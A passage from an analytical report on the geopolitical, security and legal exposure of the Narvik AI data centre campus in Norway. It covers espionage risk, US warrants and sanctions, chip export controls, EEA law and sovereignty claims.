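Most spies would try to steal a model over the internet, which they can do from anywhere. A site's location matters when spies need someone inside the building, or when the host country's security services can help catch them.

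PST warns that foreign services ask recruited insiders about workplace disputes and dissatisfaction as well as security arrangements. It also advises companies to consider suppliers they might overlook, such as the makers of their key cards. A campus under construction is hard to protect because many companies and temporary workers come and go. Someone who installs a hidden device in 2026 could use it years later, when the building holds a valuable model.

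Vetting foreign workers is hard even in a well-governed country. Norwegian employers can demand a police certificate only where the law allows it, and officials may know little about someone who has just arrived from abroad. Clearances under the Security Act are more thorough but cover only certain positions.

Two Norwegian cases show PST's ability to detect espionage and how much ordinary checks can miss. In October 2022 it arrested a Russian intelligence officer who was posing as a Brazilian researcher at the university in Tromsø, about 150 km from Narvik. In 2024 it arrested a guard at the US embassy in Oslo, where security is much stricter than at a commercial data centre, for offering information to Russia and Iran. A court convicted the guard in 2025, and an appeal was pending when PST published its assessment.

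Help from PST still gives Norway an advantage over the Gulf, where a developer may have to protect its model weights from the local security service. The advantage over the United States is smaller, because the FBI has far more resources than PST.

PST sees cyber operations as China's main intelligence threat to Norway, and reports that the Chinese group Salt Typhoon has broken into vulnerable network devices at Norwegian organisations. A site's network equipment therefore needs as much protection as its physical entrances.

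### What is public about security at Narvik

Neither Nscale nor Microsoft has published a detailed security plan for the campus. Few companies would, since publishing one would help attackers, but without it outsiders can't judge how well the site could resist an intruder or how long it could run without the grid. It isn't public who vets the staff, what protection there is against drones, or whether the government has placed the campus under the Security Act.

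Microsoft describes the general security of its data centres, which includes fences, cameras, biometric checks and metal detectors. But at Narvik it is only a tenant, and Nscale's joint venture Nordscale Operations will manage the facilities. The contracts would have to specify which company checks the guards and who can enter the computer halls, but those terms are private.

Before construction began, Narvik's councillors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and return their papers after an extraordinary meeting about what they knew only as an industrial project, according to Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025). In October 2026 two former employees of an Nscale subcontractor sued Nscale over matters including hired-in labour, strict confidentiality clauses and alleged retaliation, according to Røise's *Saksøker Nscale* (2026). If such clauses make workers afraid to speak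 up, managers may hear about security problems too late.

Since 2025, data centre operators have had to register with Norway's communications authority and maintain adequate security. Since 1 July 2026, they must also be able to give the authorities information about their customers, according to *Skjerper sikkerhetskrav* (Sævold, 2026). This could expose a foreign intelligence service that rents servers through a front company. According to the Norwegian Intelligence Service, the National Security Authority (NSM) offers advice and security testing and runs a warning system for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It is not publicly known whether that system covers Narvik.

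The campus may not qualify for much state protection. Simen Bakke, a security adviser in the Norwegian police's IT service, argues that how critical a data centre is should depend on the services it provides to society (Resvoll, 2026, *Vil ikke stemple alle datasentre som kritisk infrastruktur*). By that test, a hospital's small server room could matter more to Norway than a large campus for foreign cloud customers. More than 90% of the country's data centres have foreign owners, according to a report covered in Digi.no's *Nesten alle datasentre eies av utlendinger* (2026), so the government will often have to decide how much to spend on guarding foreign-owned sites.

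### How much safer is Narvik?

For now, a campus near Narvik is much less likely to suffer an open military attack than one in Abu Dhabi. This is due more to Norway's NATO membership than to distance, which matters little because Abu Dhabi is about 250 km from Iran and Russian missiles can easily reach Narvik. Iran attacked Gulf states that hosted American troops but had no comparable defence treaty. Russia has not openly gone to war with a NATO member in more than four years of full-scale fighting in Ukraine, although its drones have entered several members' airspace.

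NATO gives weaker protection against sabotage, such as burning a pylon or dragging an anchor across a subsea cable, than against open attack. The attacker can deny responsibility, and allies are unlikely to go to war over such damage. Protection therefore depends mostly on patrols and police work. If deterrence failed completely, Narvik could be as dangerous as the Gulf. Some American intelligence analysts increasingly fear that Russia will test the alliance.

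A move from Texas to Narvik therefore increases the risk from hostile states. An extra 1.5% chance each year of losing the whole $6.7 billion campus would be enough to cancel its annual saving on electricity compared with Germany. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war. There is no good evidence that the extra risk is that high, but a developer should count it as part of the project's cost.

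Exposure also varies among allies. Google's planned site at Kajaani in Finland is about 100 km from Russia. Southern Norway, Britain and most of Canada's proposed sites are farther from Russian bases than Narvik is. A developer worried mainly about war could pay more for power in one of these more distant places.

Other risks are much the same in any country. PST reports that North Koreans using forged identity documents have obtained remote jobs as software developers at Western companies, including in Norway. Such a worker could get into an operator's systems in Narvik as easily as in Texas, unless the operator vetted new staff properly and limited each person's access.

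## Export licences, access laws and disputes between allies

Allied governments can also exert control over the Narvik campus through laws that bind the companies there. The campus is on Norwegian land, its operator is British, its chips are American and its main customer is Microsoft. A government's control over the site depends largely on which of these companies it can give orders to.

### A request for data

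Suppose the FBI wants the files of a German company that uses Microsoft's cloud at Narvik:

1. The FBI gets a warrant from an American judge and serves it on Microsoft in the United States.
2. Microsoft has to hand over any data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad.
3. Microsoft copies the files over its own network. Norway and Nscale don't have to take part and may never find out.

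Microsoft had refused to hand over emails it stored in Dublin, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in its favour. Congress changed the law with the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

The US CLOUD Act gives providers a special right to object to a demand for data when the customer isn't American and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States. Britain has such an agreement, but Norway doesn't, so Microsoft would have to rely on the judge's general willingness to respect foreign law.

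Handing over the files could break European law, because under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, a foreign court order isn't enough to justify sending personal data abroad. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said no such transfer had happened so far.

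US surveillance law also lets American intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, as Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*.

Norwegian police who searched the Narvik data centre would probably find only encrypted disks. To get readable files, they might have to ask the US government for legal assistance, which can take months. The US government therefore has the easiest access to the data, although customers can limit that access by holding their own encryption keys.

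### An order to stop service

If the US government wants Microsoft to stop serving a customer at Narvik, it can impose sanctions that forbid American companies to do business with that customer. In February 2025 it sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

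In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any government order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. A court challenge is useful if the order is legally weak, but Microsoft would have to obey if it lost, and might have to obey during the case.

If Microsoft left Narvik altogether, Nscale would still have the buildings and probably the chips. Washington could pressure Nscale by restricting its purchases of American technology, which would also threaten all its other projects.

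| Government | Getting a customer's data | Stopping service |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Warrant or intelligence order to Microsoft | Sanctions that bind Microsoft; export restrictions on Nscale |
| Norway | Search of the site, or a request to Washington | Legal order to the operator; power rationing in an emergency |
| United Kingdom | Direct request to Microsoft in serious criminal cases; order to Nscale, which may hold only encrypted data | Sanctions that bind Nscale |

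Norway is the only one of the three that can physically shut the campus down. It can't make Microsoft keep the service running.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

American chip controls are mainly meant to keep advanced chips from China. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the licence requirement to most of the world and exempted a short list of allies. The law firm Perkins Coie lists 18 favoured places besides the United States, including Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Britain and Canada.

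Iceland and Portugal were not on the list, although both are founding members of NATO. Countries outside the list could get licences fairly easily up to a national limit, after which Washington would normally refuse further ones. Nscale's project for Microsoft at Sines in Portugal would have had to fit under that limit or use a special approval for trusted companies.

*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sets out the terms for worldwide approval. A company could build almost anywhere if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. An American company also had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States. The rule therefore favoured Norway as a host but limited how much of its computing a company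 such as Microsoft could move abroad if it wanted that approval.

The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, again with exceptions for allied companies. Part of the reasoning was that companies follow cheap power. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that they would move to places with low power prices and generous incentives, including some of doubtful loyalty to Washington. By that reasoning, a site like Narvik was a good outcome because it offered cheap power in a country Washington trusted.

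The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as the main reasons the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. The bureau promised a replacement but gave no date.

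One possible replacement would have been much stricter for allies. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in March on a draft that required American approval for AI chip exports to any country. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, the host government would have had to take part if one company owned more than 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in the country. Washington would have approved such exports only to allies that promised strict security and made "matching" investments in American AI.

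The 100,000 chips in the original Narvik plan were well below that level. But Nscale has applied for 1,800 MW across Norway, enough for about 780,000 chips at the plan's 2.3 kilowatts per chip. If the draft had become law, Norway might have had to negotiate with Washington over Nscale's expansion and pay for part of it with investment in the United States.

The Commerce Department dropped the draft about a week after the first reports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Within 14 months, less time than it takes to build a large campus, American officials had exempted Norway, scrapped the system that contained the exemption, and considered requiring a licence for almost every shipment there.

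### The rules in late 2026

Chips for Narvik appear to need no individual American licence as long as the buyer and users aren't Chinese. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Norway isn't in any of these groups.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even when the chips are going to another country. The same guidance said that legitimate data centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". That phrase suggests that the bureau thinks it could restrict the use of chips after delivery. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, points out that the bureau didn't define which operators qualify.

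Since 2009 the bureau had taken the view that supplying computing power over a network wasn't an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy chips under these controls could therefore rent them. Tan gives the example of Tencent, which agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese provider.

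The November rule narrows this gap by controlling the chips that the data centre uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and also covers customers from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. The bureau decides each case individually. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

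The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

The threshold is less than 0.4% of the computing capacity Narvik would have at 230 MW. Tencent's Japanese deal is more than 40 times the threshold, so the rule can affect large contracts in allied countries.

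Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies jointly to data centres that share work and data as a single system. It adds that a site that starts out with permitted customers needs a licence if it later passes the threshold for Chinese customers. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them. The details could change, because the bureau is taking comments until 19 January.

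The rule also formally repealed the control on model weights, which the US government had never enforced. An American developer can therefore send its weights to Narvik without the licence that the diffusion rule would have required for some transfers. The developer and its contractors largely decide how well the weights are protected there.

### What the November rule could mean for Norway

Companies have to do most of the work. Nscale and Microsoft have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, since a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary in Oslo or Singapore. Microsoft also has to add up such a customer's use across linked sites, so a small amount at Narvik could count towards a larger total. Norway's new requirement that data centres be able to provide information about their customers should make this easier to check.

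The Hamar site is the obvious Norwegian test case because TikTok's parent company is Chinese. Storing videos on ordinary servers doesn't involve the chips the rule covers. The rule would probably exempt TikTok's recommendation system, but not the training of a large language model there.

The rule also puts pressure on host governments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements. Norway is an unlikely target, since it has competent regulators and little reason to help Chinese companies get round American controls. Norway and the United States are more likely to disagree over how closely Norway should supervise data centres, and Washington would decide whether Norway had done enough.

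### European rules in Norway

Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the EU's single market to three non-members, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. When the EU passes a relevant law, these three countries agree with the EU to adopt it, and Norway then writes it into Norwegian law. Norway can comment on a proposed EU law but can't vote on it.

The GDPR has applied in Norway through the EEA since July 2018, so a European company can store personal data at Narvik under the same rules as in Germany. This is an advantage over a site in the Gulf. The EU's newer Data Act requires cloud companies to protect non-personal data, such as industrial records, from unlawful access by foreign governments. That protection covers data held in the EU, so it applies at Narvik only if the Act is adopted in the EEA.

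The EU's AI Act affects the Narvik campus mainly through the developers that use it. A developer that offers a model in the EU has to follow the Act wherever the chips are. For the most capable models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. If OpenAI served German users from Narvik, EU law would partly govern the security of the campus. The Norwegian government also sent out its own draft legislation to apply the Act for comment in June 2025.

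These laws give Microsoft a reason to resist an American warrant and expose it to a penalty if it complies too readily, but none of them cancels the warrant.

### How sovereign is Narvik?

Nscale promoted the campus in 2025 as sovereign AI infrastructure. The claim is true of its location, because the computers are in Norway, use Norwegian power and are within reach of Norwegian inspectors and courts.

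Nscale is British, though its largest shareholder is the Norwegian company Aker. If Nscale goes ahead with its New York listing, it will also be subject to American securities regulation.

The operation of the site is also divided between Nscale's joint venture with Nordkraft, which looks after the facilities, and Microsoft, which runs the cloud service. Microsoft's role matters more to a Norwegian ministry worried about a crisis, because whoever controls the software and passwords decides which customers can use the chips.

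The claim is weakest on law. Norwegian and EEA law apply to everything on the site, but American law also applies to Microsoft and the chips. Choosing Narvik over another Microsoft site doesn't protect a customer from American warrants.

Norway has more control over its national supercomputer, Olivia, which opened in Norway in 2025. A Norwegian public company owns and runs it. Olivia has 304 Nvidia chips, compared with the 100,000 once planned for Narvik. It also depends on an American supplier for its next upgrade, so public ownership doesn't make Norway independent.

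A contract could bring Narvik closer to the claim by reserving part of the campus for Norwegian users in an emergency, on machines run by Norwegian staff who hold the encryption keys. The partners have promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access, but they haven't published terms that show whether Microsoft has to honour that promise.

### What each side fears

The US government worries that it will lose control of chips once they are exported. It can refuse further shipments, but recovering chips already delivered is much harder. Checking on customers abroad takes staff, and Tan cites US government auditors' findings that checks on physical exports already stretch the bureau. On this view, an ally with good courts and police is the best foreign host, though still harder to supervise than a site in Texas.

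The allies fear that they will build large parts of their economies on chips and cloud services that Washington can restrict. They have few other suppliers, because Chinese chips are scarce and the Commerce Department warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips when it withdrew the diffusion rule. Tan expects that tighter cloud controls would cause friction with host countries, because Washington would be regulating infrastructure on their soil.

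Both fears are reasonable, but the allies would lose more from a sudden break. If chip deliveries stopped, the machines at Narvik would keep working for some time, as long as Microsoft stayed, but they would quickly fall behind, and Nscale couldn't fill its later buildings. The United States would lose some export income and a small part of its companies' capacity.

### Did the disputes of 2025 and 2026 touch compute?

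The worst recent dispute between Washington and the Nordic countries was over Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. On 17 January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Norway, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Britain, until the United States could buy the island. He dropped the threat four days later after talks with NATO's secretary general. The tariffs would have applied to goods sold to the United States, so they wouldn't have stopped chip shipments to Europe. But some European politicians wanted to retaliate with an EU trade law that can restrict American digital services.

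The trade dispute between the United States and Canada involved electricity more directly than chips. In March 2025 Ontario answered American tariffs with a 25% surcharge on electricity sold to Michigan, Minnesota and New York. It suspended the surcharge a day later, after Trump threatened to double the tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium. In June Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days.

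On 21 August 2025, the EU and the United States published a trade statement in which the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with Washington's. Four days later, Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries that tax or regulate American technology companies, and to restrict exports of "Chips" to them. He didn't name any countries, but the EU, Britain and several other allies have such taxes or rules.

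Britain had a milder dispute with the United States. In December 2025 Washington suspended talks on a technology agreement that covered AI, partly because of disagreements over food standards and Britain's digital services tax. The two countries had signed the agreement during the state visit when OpenAI announced Stargate UK. OpenAI didn't mention the suspension when it paused the project four months later.

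None of these disputes is known to have stopped a chip shipment to an allied data centre. That is moderately reassuring, because some of them were serious and Washington could have blocked shipments. But the August threat shows that an American president is willing to link chip exports to unrelated complaints. Narvik will be most exposed in 2027, when Microsoft's Rubin chips are due and the first buildings cannot start earning money without them.
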